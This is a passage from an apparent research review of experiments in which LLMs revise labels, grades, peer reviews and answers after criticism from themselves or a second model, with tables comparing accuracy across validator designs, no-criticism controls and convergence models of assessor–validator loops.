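Revising more than once added almost nothing. Tao and colleagues had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 revise multiple-choice answers up to five times, using their own earlier answers or each other's. Accuracy rose only in the first revision, and only when the other model was the stronger of the two, and the gain did not last. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, lost 0.4 and 1.1 percentage points when they revised their own answers to the same items once. Tao and colleagues did not test these newer models on film ratings, so the fall in rating accuracy was found only in models from 2024 and early 2025.

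### Labels that a second call could only withdraw

Dunivin and colleagues allowed a much narrower kind of revision in the email-labelling project. Their labels record which considerations people raised when discussing whether an open-source project had succeeded in its probationary period at the Apache Software Foundation. For example, one label covers the involvement of the project's mentors, and another covers the project's technical and market appeal.

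Before the researchers wrote the checking prompt, one of them read 60 positive labels of each of six kinds and found that between 8% and 53% of each kind were invalid. GPT-4o had sometimes misread a label's definition and sometimes mistaken an argument about a criterion, such as whether a rule applies at all, for a judgement based on it. The researchers described both errors in the prompt for the second call and used it on the four kinds with the most errors. The second call could withdraw a positive label only if none of the reasons for it were valid, and it was not given the negative labels.

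The published rates for the 60 audited labels of each kind correspond to the counts below. Withdrawing an invalid label counts as a repair, and withdrawing a valid one counts as damage.

| Label | Invalid ones withdrawn | Valid ones withdrawn | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor engagement | 27 of 32 | 7 of 28 | 28 | 48 |
| Technical and market appeal | 21 of 28 | 2 of 32 | 32 | 51 |
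| Cultural alignment | 12 of 16 | 3 of 44 | 44 | 53 |
| Policy compliance | 7 of 12 | 0 of 48 | 48 | 55 |

All four improved. The mentor labels did so even though the second call withdrew a quarter of the valid ones, because more than half of the labels it checked were wrong. If 57 of the 60 had been valid, withdrawing valid and invalid labels at the same rates would have removed about 14 valid labels and two or three invalid ones.

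Dunivin and colleagues then estimated accuracy for the whole collection from 150 random emails, plus audited positive labels because some kinds were rare. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a classifier finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.79 for mentor engagement and from 0.52 to 0.69 for technical and market appeal. The other two scores both started at 0.83 and rose by 0.05 and 0.04.

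These gains depended on a lot of human work. The researchers used the same audit to choose the error types for the prompt and to test it, which probably overstates the gains. They had also tightened their rule about arguments over criteria after seeing how often GPT-4o confused these with judgements. They applied the stricter rule to the 150 reference emails and included it in the second call, but the first labels were made before the rule changed. This gave the second call an advantage, which matters most for policy compliance, where such confusions were the most common error, and least for mentor engagement and technical appeal, where GPT-4o had mostly misread the definition.

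A second call that can only withdraw labels can't add ones that the first call missed. The reference rate for the technical label was about 5% of the 150 emails. GPT-4o applied it to 4.0%, and checking reduced that to 3.3%. The drop is one email, but further checking of this kind could only widen the gap from the reference rate.

In *AI Annotation Orchestration*, Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues (2025) let the second model replace labels as well as reject them. GPT-5, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 1,881 messages from 30 online maths tutoring sessions by the tutor's teaching move, such as prompting the student or correcting an error. Then either the same model or one of the other two compared each label with the written definitions and kept or changed it. On average, self-checking nearly doubled agreement with the reference labels (Cohen's kappa), and checking by another model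 raised it by 37%. Some pairs of models did better than self-checking, while others made the labels worse.

However, Gemini helped create those reference labels. One researcher and Gemini each labelled every message, and wherever they agreed, their label became the reference. They disagreed on 501 messages, and a reviewer who didn't know which label was whose chose Gemini's 53% of the time. Because the reference labels were made this way, Gemini's labels matched about 88% of them. When Gemini checks another model's labels, some of the apparent gain in accuracy may come from moving those labels closer to Gemini's.

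The improvement from self-checking is more surprising, because Tao and colleagues found the opposite for film ratings. Much of the difference may come from how clearly the labels are defined. Each teaching move has criteria and examples, so a model can find that its first label breaks a rule, but it has no comparable rule for choosing between a 7 and an 8 when it rereads a film review.

*Agent-as-Peer-Debriefer* (Lin, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a looser task in which a model invents its own labels for interview passages. Three further model calls, each with a different analytical outlook, then rename, merge, split or move those labels. In one set of interviews about software quality, the share of GPT-5's labels that resembled a label written by human researchers rose from 23.6% to at most 46.9%. Revision without a particular outlook raised it to 32.3%.

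Lin and colleagues call this a match rate rather than accuracy, because a label that no human wrote may still be valid. Their test for a match was also lenient, since the required similarity score of 0.7 after rescaling corresponds to a cosine similarity of only 0.4 on the usual scale from −1 to 1. Several labels could match the same human label, so repeating a matching label could raise the match rate. In the condition with the highest match rate, the share of GPT-5's labels that were distinct from one another fell from 25.9% to 11.2%. On interviews with university teachers, a theory-focused revision barely changed GPT-5's match rate but reduced the share of human labels that GPT-5 recovered from 42.3% to 35.9%.

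Other evidence suggests that LLMs share ways of interpreting text that differ from people's. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) compares the labels that five LLMs and three people gave to 2,210 messages. It measures overlap as the number of labels two coders share divided by the number that either used. Overlap averaged about 0.52 between people, on messages that more than one of them had coded, and ranged from 0.37 to 0.68 between pairs of models. Between models and people, it averaged 0.30. Revision by a second model can therefore make labels more like those of other LLMs without making them more like a person's.

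### Judges that had to reach a consensus

A second model that revises ratings on a scale can make them too high or too low, and it may push consistently in one direction. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured such a push in *Beyond Consensus*, which is unrelated to the paper of the same name by Jain and colleagues. Six models scored 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries of English news articles from 1 to 5 on several criteria. The reference was the average of two or three human scores.

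In the simplest arrangement, one judge scored each text alone. In the consensus arrangement, the same model played a strict judge and a lenient judge. Each scored the text independently, then went through four rounds of reading the other's scores and reasons and revising its own. The result was the average of their last scores.

The consensus scores were further from the human scores than the single judge's were. The table gives each arrangement's average score and root mean squared error, which is the square root of the measure Tao and colleagues used. All figures are averages over the six models.

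| Arrangement | Essays: mean score | Essays: error | Summaries: mean score | Summaries: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 3.49 | | 4.29 | |
| Single judge | 3.35 | 0.644 | 3.94 | 0.682 |
| Strict and lenient judges | 2.90 | 0.935 | 3.83 | 0.813 |
| The same, with scores hidden | 2.77 | 1.040 | 3.67 | 0.994 |
| Two neutral judges | 3.25 | 0.733 | 3.96 | 0.687 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.73 | 0.973 | 3.67 | 0.884 |
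| Lenient judge alone | 3.57 | 0.582 | 4.23 | 0.498 |

Song, Kim and colleagues compared variants and found that most of the harm came from the judges' roles. Two neutral judges who exchanged scores and reasons in the same way did almost as well as a single judge on the summaries and somewhat worse on the essays. Simple anchoring on each other's scores does not explain the harm, because hiding the scores made the error larger and left the two judges further apart.

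The strict judge also had more influence than the lenient one. Working alone, the strict judge scored the essays 0.75 points below the human average, and the lenient judge scored them 0.09 points above it. The midpoint of their scores would have been about 0.33 points below the human average, but their consensus was 0.59 points below it.

The prompts for the essays may explain part of this imbalance. In the revision rounds, the lenient judge was told to lower any high score it had given without evidence, but the strict judge was told only that it could raise scores that were too harsh. The prompts for the summaries were worded more evenly, and there the consensus fell only 0.12 points below the midpoint, compared with 0.26 for the essays.

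Agreement between judges was a poor guide to accuracy. The strict and lenient versions of Qwen3.5-9B gave essay scores that were a point apart at first and almost identical after one exchange, yet their error was 1.077, compared with 0.640 for the same model judging alone. Gemma 3 4B's two judges stayed about 0.6 points apart throughout, and the average of their scores was as accurate as a single judge's score. GPT-4o-mini's average score fell from 3.08 to 2.45 over the rounds, moving further from the human average of 3.49.

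Accuracy did improve for some models. Gemma 3 12B scored summaries more accurately after the strict and lenient judges had discussed them, and Qwen3.5-27B did better on both tasks with two neutral judges than as a single judge. But when Song, Kim and colleagues assigned the two roles to different models, none of the four pairings they tried beat the best single judge.

The result applies to grading loops more directly than the maths experiments do, because the judges revised ratings after reading reasons. Unlike in a loop, neither judge could accept or return the other's assessment, and the final score was an average. A validator told to be strict would have at least as much influence if the exchange continued until the validator had no objections.

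The lenient judge had lower error largely because the human scores were high and most models scored too low, so almost any upward shift in scores would have reduced the error. Its ranking of the texts matched the human ranking slightly less well than the single judge's did. Its lower error therefore does not establish that leniency improves judgement.

*CAFES* (Su, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses such a push deliberately. The system scores university essays about charts and diagrams on ten traits, from grammar to organisation. A weaker model gives the first scores. GPT-4o then lists only the essay's strengths, because earlier research had found that models grade more strictly than humans. In a further step, GPT-4o reads that list and revises the scores.

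Su and colleagues tested the system on 1,054 essays with 11 different models as the first scorer. Average agreement with human scores rose from 0.29 to 0.36 after revision, on a measure that equals 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large differences more heavily. The largest gains were in scores for the variety of grammar and vocabulary, where the first scorers had concentrated on errors and overlooked merits. Stronger scorers sometimes became less accurate. For example, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with people on how persuasively an essay justified its claims fell from 0.55 to 0.44. The comparison also mixes two changes, because the revised scores were accompanied by positive feedback and were produced by a different, usually stronger, model.

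### Reviews that readers preferred

The largest experiment on revising assessments reversed the usual roles, with people writing the assessments and LLMs critiquing them. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference whose reviewers assess each submitted paper in writing and score it from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews to receive feedback from a system that combined five calls to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

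The system checked reviews for vague comments, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Its input included the paper and the text of the review but not the scores. Reviewers received the feedback about an hour after they submitted the review and could ignore it. The system did not check their revisions.

Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. All 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result doesn't cover reviews where less of the advice was taken.

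A review that people prefer is not necessarily more accurate. Revised reviews were 80 words longer on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite research in which length influenced people's evaluations of peer reviews. Most of the feedback asked reviewers to be more specific, and a mistaken criticism can become more specific without becoming correct. Feedback about misunderstandings could have corrected factual errors, but the system rarely gave any because it had to be certain and quote the passage the reviewer had missed.

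In one published example, a reviewer asked how a method performed on the Llama model. After feedback that the paper already reported results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked instead about Llama 3 on another dataset. The revision corrected the oversight, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer's judgement of the paper had improved.

The scores show little sign that feedback changed reviewers' judgement. During the review period, 8.1% of reviewers who received feedback edited a score, compared with 7.5% of the others, and the average change in scores did not differ significantly. Acceptance rates were 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that could be due to chance. Improvements and errors in individual scores could have cancelled out, but detecting them would require a reference label for each paper's quality, which conferences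 don't have. Two committees that independently judged the same papers for the NeurIPS conference in 2014 disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

Thakkar and colleagues don't claim greater accuracy. Their summary for the conference's blog, *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, lists improvements in specificity, engagement and actionability. These qualities are worthwhile in a review that a paper's author has to respond to, but a project that needs correct grades can't rely on them.

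### Why the results point in different directions

The task explains part of the difference. An email either fits a label's definition or it doesn't, so a reviser can look for a specific contradiction, and a wrong label has only one alternative. Ratings on a ten-point scale offer neither advantage. But the type of assessment can't be the whole explanation, because revision made essay scores more accurate in Su and colleagues' study and less accurate in Song, Kim and colleagues' experiment.

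Accuracy also depended on the evidence the reviser had. The models that revised film ratings had only an earlier opinion and a hint that they might disagree with it, while Dunivin and colleagues' second call had a description of errors that a person found in the same collection. Criticism alone did not guarantee improvement. The strict and lenient judges read detailed reasons in every round, but those reasons came from assigned attitudes, so they would have been much the same whether a score was too high or too low.

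For ratings, the effect of a push in one direction follows from a short calculation. Let *b* be the average error before revision, negative if scores are too low, and suppose revision moves every score by the same amount *s*. Then

new mean squared error = old mean squared error + 2*bs* + *s*².

The error falls only if *s* has the opposite sign to *b* and is less than twice its size. On the Korean essays, the single judge's scores were already 0.14 points too low on average, and consensus lowered them by another 0.45. A uniform shift of that size would raise the root mean squared error from 0.64 to about 0.86, which is most of the increase to 0.94 that Song, Kim and colleagues observed. This estimate is rough because it treats averages over six models as if they described a single model. Su and colleagues shifted scores upwards, against the known bias, and this mostly improved accuracy.

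Withdrawing labels worked for the emails for the same reason, because GPT-4o had applied those labels too freely. One-way correction is reasonable if the direction of the first-pass errors is known, and finding that direction requires reference labels. Two-way correction doesn't require knowing the direction, but the reviser must be able to tell which assessments are wrong, and the models that revised film ratings could barely do that.

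In the email, tutoring and *CAFES* experiments, the second call made the change itself, so no assessor had to accept its objections. In a loop, the assessor writes the revision and may reject some objections. The gains that Dunivin and colleagues measured would therefore carry over unchanged only if the assessor accepted every objection, including those that removed seven valid mentor labels.

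## Is the gain due to the criticism or to a second attempt?

When accuracy rises after a round of revision, the validator's criticism is only one possible cause. The assessor has also used more computation and made a second attempt, and models often answer the same question differently on different attempts. In some pipelines, a stronger model writes the second version. Comparing accuracy before and after revision therefore can't show how much of the gain is due to the criticism.

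Retrying can produce much of the gain without a reviewer. In Yang's experiment on olympiad maths, a model solved 56.8% of the problems in one attempt and 78.8% when it could try again after learning that an answer had failed. A pipeline with a planner and a dedicated reviewer solved 85.2%. Retrying alone therefore gained 22 percentage points over a single attempt, compared with 28.4 for the pipeline. However, the retries relied on an evaluator with access to reference answers, which a grading pipeline normally lacks.

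Tanveer's 12-point gain from the mid-tier validator is open to the same doubt, because it was measured against no review. The solver might have made some of the same repairs if told only to try again.

In a no-report control, the model receives an instruction to revise but no criticism, so any further gain in the criticised version is evidence for the criticism. In two experiments on whole documents, both scored by LLMs, much of the gain remained without criticism. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) reports final scores of 78% with feedback and 74% without it, using the same rounds and budget. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), the scores of patent drafts rose from 5.43 to 6.71 with a judge's guidance and to 6.33 with generic revision.

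### When the second model simply answers again

Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, studied pipelines in which a second model rewrites the first model's draft. They used two pairs of models, one weaker and one stronger in each: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with GPT-5-mini, and GPT-4o-mini with Gemini 3 Flash. The tasks were 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 451 expert questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE), all multiple choice, and 1,054 programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

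They compared four conditions:

1. The weaker model answers alone.
2. The stronger model receives the question and the weaker model's draft, with instructions to find errors and give its own best answer.
3. The stronger model answers alone, using the prompt from condition 1.
4. The stronger model receives the review prompt from condition 2, but with an empty draft. For multiple-choice questions the draft consists of two generic sentences and an arbitrary letter, and for programming it is a skeleton that does nothing.

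If *A*₁ to *A*₄ are the accuracies in these conditions, the gain from revision splits into three parts:

*A*₂ − *A*₁ = (*A*₃ − *A*₁) + (*A*₄ − *A*₃) + (*A*₂ − *A*₄).

The first part of the gain is the re-solving effect, the gain from giving the stronger model the question without the draft. The second is the scaffold effect, the value of the review prompt and of having something in the form of a draft. The third is the content effect, the value of what the weaker model wrote.

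| Task and pair | 1. Weaker alone | 2. Stronger revises | 3. Stronger alone | 4. Empty draft | Re-solving | Scaffold | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, first pair | 61.6% | 79.3% | 76.3% | 74.7% | +14.6 | −1.5 | +4.5 |
| GPQA, second pair | 33.3% | 87.4% | 89.9% | 90.4% | +56.6 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| HLE, first pair | 12.6% | 20.2% | 17.5% | 18.4% | +4.9 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| HLE, second pair | 11.3% | 37.5% | 41.7% | 39.9% | +30.4 | −1.8 | −2.4 |
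| Programming, first pair | 50.6% | 83.9% | 61.1% | 87.0% | +10.5 | +25.9 | −3.1 |
| Programming, second pair | 28.5% | 78.1% | 43.1% | 86.0% | +14.6 | +42.9 | −7.9 |

On the multiple-choice questions, most of the gain came from the stronger model answering again. None of the four content effects was statistically distinguishable from zero. In the first pair, revision corrected 51 wrong GPQA answers and changed 16 right ones to wrong. On 35 of the 51 corrected questions, the stronger model was also right in both conditions where it never saw the draft, and on 11 of the other 16 it was also wrong in both.

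For the second pair, sending the question directly to the stronger model produced more correct answers than having it revise the draft, and needed one call instead of two. Direct routing got 178 GPQA questions right against 173 for revision, and 188 HLE questions against 169. The HLE difference is borderline (p = 0.051 on the test that Ning and colleagues use), with 52 questions right only with direct routing and 33 only with revision. For the first pair, revision did slightly better than direct routing on both sets, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

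On the programming problems, the stronger model wrote more correct programs when it started from an empty skeleton than when it started from the weaker model's draft. In the first pair, the loss from using the draft grew from 0.6 points on easy problems to 5.1 on hard ones. Ning and colleagues suggest that the stronger model kept faulty parts of the draft that it would have avoided if it had started afresh.

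The large scaffold effect is harder to interpret because condition 4 adds two things to condition 3, a skeleton and a prompt that calls for careful checking. Ning and colleagues did not test that prompt without a draft, so the prompt may account for much of the effect.

They also reversed the roles, so that the stronger model wrote the draft and the weaker one revised it. The content effect on GPQA was +14.6 points for the first pair and +26.8 for the second, so a good draft helped a weak reviser. But the weaker model's revisions still lowered accuracy, from 77.3% to 72.2% in the first pair and from 89.9% to 57.6% in the second. On the programming problems, however, the weaker model improved the stronger model's drafts, from 59.5% to 64.6% and from 43.7% to 51.6%.

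These experiments concern answers and programs, and the first model received no criticism. They apply most directly to pipelines where a second model changes labels itself, such as the one for tutoring messages. In that pipeline, the control corresponding to condition 3 is the checking model's own first-pass labels, which Ahtisham and colleagues collected. Choosing a label from a fixed list is more like answering a multiple-choice question than writing a program. If the checker is the stronger model, the first explanation to rule out is that the gain comes from re-solving the task.

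The same explanation can apply to a loop with a validator. If the validator works out its own grade and mentions it in the criticism, and the assessor adopts it, the loop has produced a grade that the validator could have given alone. Comparing the loop's grades with those the validator gives when grading every item from scratch would show whether the exchange added anything.

### Revising with and without criticism

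Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested loops in which criticism does go back to the model that wrote the output. They started with 1,080 responses to instructions containing 1,664 requirements that a program can check, such as length, format and the use of certain keywords. Two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, had written the responses. Each model revised its own responses only if the validator, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found fault with them.

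The blind validator saw only the response, while the informed validator also saw the instruction with its requirements. In the no-report control, the model that wrote the response could still see the instruction and was told only to revise its response. In a fourth arrangement, the checking program supplied a perfect list of the requirements that the response had failed. The same program scored every revision, so no LLM judged the results.

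Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 questions answered from background knowledge and 300 arithmetic problems, using Llama-3.1-8B as the reviser. For the questions, the blind validator saw the question and answer but not the background knowledge. For the arithmetic problems, it saw the solution but not the problem. The table shows the results after one round.

| Arrangement | Requirements met | Questions right | Arithmetic right |
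|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind validator | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed validator | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No-report control | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Perfect defect list | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the instructions, the models gained 3.8 points when they revised with the informed validator's criticism and 2.5 points when they revised without criticism. Only the difference of 1.3 points can be credited to the validator, although a before-and-after comparison would credit it with all 3.8. On a subset of 300 responses that Kumar and colleagues used for further tests, revising without criticism did slightly better, gaining 5.9 points in the first round against 4.8 with the validator. They therefore do not claim that informed criticism beat no criticism on this task.

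The blind validator's criticism brought no extra repairs and about six times as much damage. With it, the models repaired 90 requirements and damaged 331, compared with 98 repaired and 56 damaged without any criticism. The validator had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331 damaged requirements. It had not mentioned the other 146, which the models broke while editing something else. Something similar could happen in grading with several criteria, where an objection to one score prompts the assessor to rewrite the whole assessment and change scores that nobody had questioned.

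Kumar and colleagues also ran three rounds on the subset of 300, where the models initially met 85.1% of the requirements. With the blind validator, this fell to 73.1%, then 70.6%, then 68.3%. With the informed validator, it rose by 4.8, 2.5 and 0.2 points to about 92.6%, close to the 93.1% with the perfect list. The no-report control ended at 89.9%, slightly below its level after one round. Informed criticism therefore beat the control after three rounds, but not after one. This advantage depended on sampling the validator three times per round. With only one sample per round, the final figure was 87.4%.

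A real validator would usually know more than the blind one, which didn't know what the response was supposed to do. In a follow-up, Kumar and colleagues showed the validator the user's request with the checkable requirements removed, as if these were in a system prompt it could not see. Although the validator now knew roughly what the user wanted, one round of its criticism still lowered the share of requirements met by 8.0 points, and two repetitions gave losses of 8.0 and 8.4. The result was 13.9 points below the no-report control.

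### Why "revise" alone did most harm to arithmetic

On the arithmetic problems, asking Llama to revise without criticism gave worse results than using any of the validators. Llama had solved 265 of the 300 problems, and in revising it damaged 69 of those solutions and repaired 11 of the 35 wrong ones. The repair rate of 31% was close to the roughly 37% for failed requirements in the instruction task, but Llama damaged 26% of its correct solutions, compared with a damage rate of about 4% for requirements already met in the instruction task.

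Kumar and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation, that a model can reread the instruction to check whether its answer meets a requirement, but has nothing further to consult when checking a finished calculation. This explanation is incomplete, since a model can also redo a calculation, but it would help explain why telling a small model to revise leads it to abandon a correct answer.

The control also reopened every solution, while a validator returns only those it objects to. On this task, the "perfect defect list" marked answers as wrong without identifying the mistake. The gap between 69% and 91% therefore comes mainly from leaving correct solutions alone, and is little evidence of the value of detailed criticism. To isolate that value, a control would have to reopen exactly the solutions the validator returned, but leave out its reasons.

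For ratings, the closest existing equivalent of a no-report control is the self-revision in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, which made film ratings less accurate than fresh ones. If graders behave the same way, revision with criticism could beat the no-report control and still leave grades worse than the initial ones. An experiment on a grading loop therefore needs to compare the criticized revisions with both the control and the initial grades.

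The clearest evidence that criticism can help comes from runs in which Kumar and colleagues replaced the validator with Claude Haiku 4.5, using 300 items per task. The changes below are in percentage points from the starting level.

| Task | Blind Haiku | Informed Haiku | No-report control | Perfect defect list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | −9.2 | +7.1 | +5.9 | +7.4 |
| Questions | −7.3 | +15.7 | −3.0 | +4.7 |
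| Arithmetic | −3.7 | +5.7 | −19.3 | +3.0 |

Informed criticism from Haiku helped on all three tasks, and did so again in both repetitions. On the questions and the arithmetic, it helped more than being told with perfect accuracy which answers were wrong, so it must have contained something useful beyond that.

Haiku's feedback could have explained the mistake or just given the right answer. Haiku is a stronger model than Llama-3.1-8B and was given the background knowledge for the questions, so part of the gain may come from Haiku solving them itself. Access to that knowledge was not enough, however, since Gemini had it too and raised accuracy on the questions by only 1.3 points, which could be due to chance.

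*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports gains even when a model criticises itself. Adding an explicit critique before each revision improved maths results in most settings. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 58.0% on a set of 500 problems and from 0% to 6.67% (two problems out of 30) on a harder competition.

### Does the accuracy of the complaints decide the outcome?

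Kumar and colleagues, like Tanveer, argue that the precision of a validator's complaints matters more than the number of errors it finds. In the first experiment, the number of repaired requirements varied only from 90 to 128 across the arrangements, while the number damaged ranged from 13 with the perfect list to 331 with the blind validator.

They tested the idea by changing the form of the informed validator's report on the subset of 300 responses. The table's false complaint rate is the share of satisfied requirements that the report faulted.

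| Report | False complaint rate | Change in requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect defect list | 1.2% | +7.4 points |
| Written criticism | 51.9% | +5.9 points |
| Labels of failed requirements | 60.5% | +1.3 points |
| Score from 1 to 5 | not applicable | +3.6 points |
| No report | not applicable | +5.9 points |

The three reports that named faults ranked as expected. But written criticism did no better than no report, even though the validator had all the requirements, and a bare score did worse than no report. A pipeline that returns a grade with only "3 out of 5" may therefore prompt the assessor to change something without helping it decide what.

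The support for the precision account is weaker than these rankings suggest. Kumar and colleagues wrongly predicted a different order for the instruction task and noticed the pattern in precision only afterwards. They then correctly predicted that the pattern would hold for the questions and the arithmetic. However, each of those tests ranked only three arrangements, so the predicted order had a one-in-six chance of appearing by luck. One of the three was the perfect list, which was almost certain to rank first. Kumar and colleagues present the account as "a description consistent with every loop we ran ...".

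Another of their experiments counts against a simple version of this idea. When they asked the validator whether a response met every requirement, instead of whether it was good, the false complaint rate fell from 55.3% to 40.5%, and the validator sent back 228 of the 300 responses instead of 275. But the gain after revision did not grow. It was 5.5 points with the new question and 6.5 with the old one, a difference within the noise.

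The results with Haiku also show that precision isn't enough. The perfect list had no false complaints on the questions or the arithmetic, but the less reliable Haiku achieved larger gains because its reports gave more information. The no-report control had no false complaints either, yet it damaged the arithmetic more than any validator did. Kumar and colleagues allow for this by treating the pressure to revise as a separate source of harm.

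Evidence from olympiad maths is similarly divided. Tanveer's comparison of validators gives the account weak support. In Yang's experiment, correct criticism changed the next answer 33.6% of the time when it came from the more precise reviewer and 93.5% of the time in the group discussion. It led to a repair in 5.1% of cases with the reviewer and 28.6% in the discussion. The discussion solved 89.2% of the problems, and the pipeline with the reviewer solved 85.2%. The two systems differed in other ways, including who had to approve an answer, so how often criticism changed the answer may not explain the whole difference in problems solved.

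Together, the experiments suggest that precise criticism limits damage by giving the assessor fewer reasons to change correct judgments, but that fixing errors also requires criticism that contains usable information and an assessor that acts on it.

### A validator that never sees the material

Some pipelines show the validator only the grade and the reasons for it, which uses fewer tokens than sending the essay or transcript again. Such a validator can detect contradictions in the rationale or scores that don't add up, but it can't check whether the rationale matches the student's work.

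Kumar and colleagues give an example from a system that answers questions using retrieved passages. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that the passages didn't include the cost. A validator shown only this cautious reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When also shown the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

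A better model does not make up for missing evidence. Kumar and colleagues had three models decide whether a document supported each of 1,100 claims. This task is closer to assessment than the revision experiments are, because it produces verdicts. The models' balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7% without the document and 77.5% to 79.5% with it, where guessing would give 50%. The most expensive model cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but without the document it was still far less accurate than the cheapest was with it.

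A validator in this position may object too often as well as too rarely. When Gemini checked sentences in news summaries without the article, it flagged 93% of the wrong sentences and 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the wrong sentences and 31% of the correct ones. If a grading validator had these rates, one round with the assessor from the earlier example would lower accuracy from 80% to about 55% without the material and to about 74% with it. Seeing the material would prevent most of the loss, but the validator would still send back too many correct grades for revision.

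The validator also needs to see the grading criteria if its criticism is to help more than another attempt. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models answer 30 specialised questions each, with up to five attempts per question. They measured how many of the criteria a model failed on its first attempt were met in its best later one. Independent new attempts repaired 36.5% of these failures. Telling the model only that it had failed repaired 34.4%, and full written criticism from a model that couldn't see the criteria repaired 36.8%. Criticism from a model that could see them repaired 73.8%, but that critic could reveal exactly what the scoring would reward. The study also tested answers rather than assessments.

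A reference answer is a poor substitute for the source material when many answers are acceptable. In the news-summary test, Gemini did no better with a correct reference summary in place of the article than with neither. Giving it both, rather than the article alone, raised false alarms on correct sentences from 31% to 70%, perhaps because Gemini flagged anything the reference left out. On questions with one correct answer, a reference helped. By analogy, a validator with a reference essay might fault a grader for crediting a good point that the essay omits, while an answer key for a factual quiz should cause less trouble.

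The validator may not need all of the material. When Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini only the source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the whole source. False alarms rose from 3.4 to 3.7 per error-free answer. For long essays or interviews, a validator given only relevant excerpts could therefore catch most unsupported reasons. Excerpts would be less useful for finding credit the assessor overlooked, because they are chosen to match the assessor's reasons, which don't mention the overlooked passages.

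## What does the number of rounds show?

Most loops run without reference labels, but their logs record how many rounds each assessment took. That number is not necessarily a measure of quality. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a project that translates mathematical texts into Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. A reviewing model examined 14 translated sections and accepted three on the first review, seven on the second, three on the third and one on the fourth. The paper suggests that the feedback was specific enough to act on, but adds that a stronger evaluation would need an independent assessment of the accepted sections.

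Other explanations fit the same counts. An assessment may pass quickly because it was right from the start, because the validator was lenient, or because the assessor gave in at once. A long exchange may mean the item was hard, the validator kept repeating a bad objection, or the assessor kept refusing a good one. Projects also count rounds differently. The section that passed on its fourth review took three rounds, but a project that counts reviews would record four.

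### How two scores converge

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a group whose members repeatedly replace their opinions with weighted averages of one another's. A simplified version fits a loop with a validator. Suppose the validator has a fixed view *v* of the right score, and in each round the assessor moves a fraction *w* of the way towards it. If the assessor starts at *x*₀, its score after *t* rounds is

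*x*ₜ = *v* + (*x*₀ − *v*)·(1 − *w*)ᵗ.

The gap between the two models shrinks by the same factor in every round, and the true score does not appear in the formula.

In one example, the assessor's first score is 8, the validator's score is 5, the reference label is 7 and *w* is 0.5. Over three rounds, the assessor's score moves to 6.5, then 5.75, then 5.375. Its distance from the reference label falls from 1 to 0.5, then rises to 1.25 and 1.625. If the validator accepts any score less than one point from its own, the loop stops after two rounds at 5.75, which is further from the reference label than the first score was.

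The table varies this example, keeping the validator's view at 5 and the reference label at 7.

| Variation | First score | *w* | Validator accepts a gap under | Rounds | Final score | Distance from 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5.75 | 1.25 |
| More compliant assessor | 8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 5.60 | 1.40 |
| More stubborn assessor | 8 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 5.98 | 1.02 |
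| More lenient validator | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Correct first score | 7 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5.50 | 1.50 |
| First score matches the validator's | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 5.00 | 2.00 |

Two of these loops stop after one round, but one ends half a point from the reference label and the other ends 1.4 points away. The loop that runs no rounds gives the worst grade because both models made the same mistake. If the reference label were 5 instead of 7, every round would improve the grade, but the round counts in the table would stay the same.

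An assessor may also keep giving weight to its first score. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) describes a variant of DeGroot's model, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people keep giving some weight to their initial opinion. An assessor that always gives half its weight to its own first score of 8 and half to the validator's 5 will stay at 6.5. The 1.5-point gap between the assessor and the validator never closes, so the loop runs until it reaches its cap, even though the grade is as close to the truth as any in the table.

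LLMs only partly follow the averaging model. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, had networks of 20 agents, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, discuss topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. Another model scored each message from "against" to "for". Disagreement shrank exponentially, with a half-life close to the one the averaging model predicts. The averaging model also predicts that the agents will end up at a weighted average of their initial opinions, but this gave the right category (for, neutral or against) only 32% of the time, no better than guessing. The agents tended to drift against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism, whatever most of them had thought at the start.

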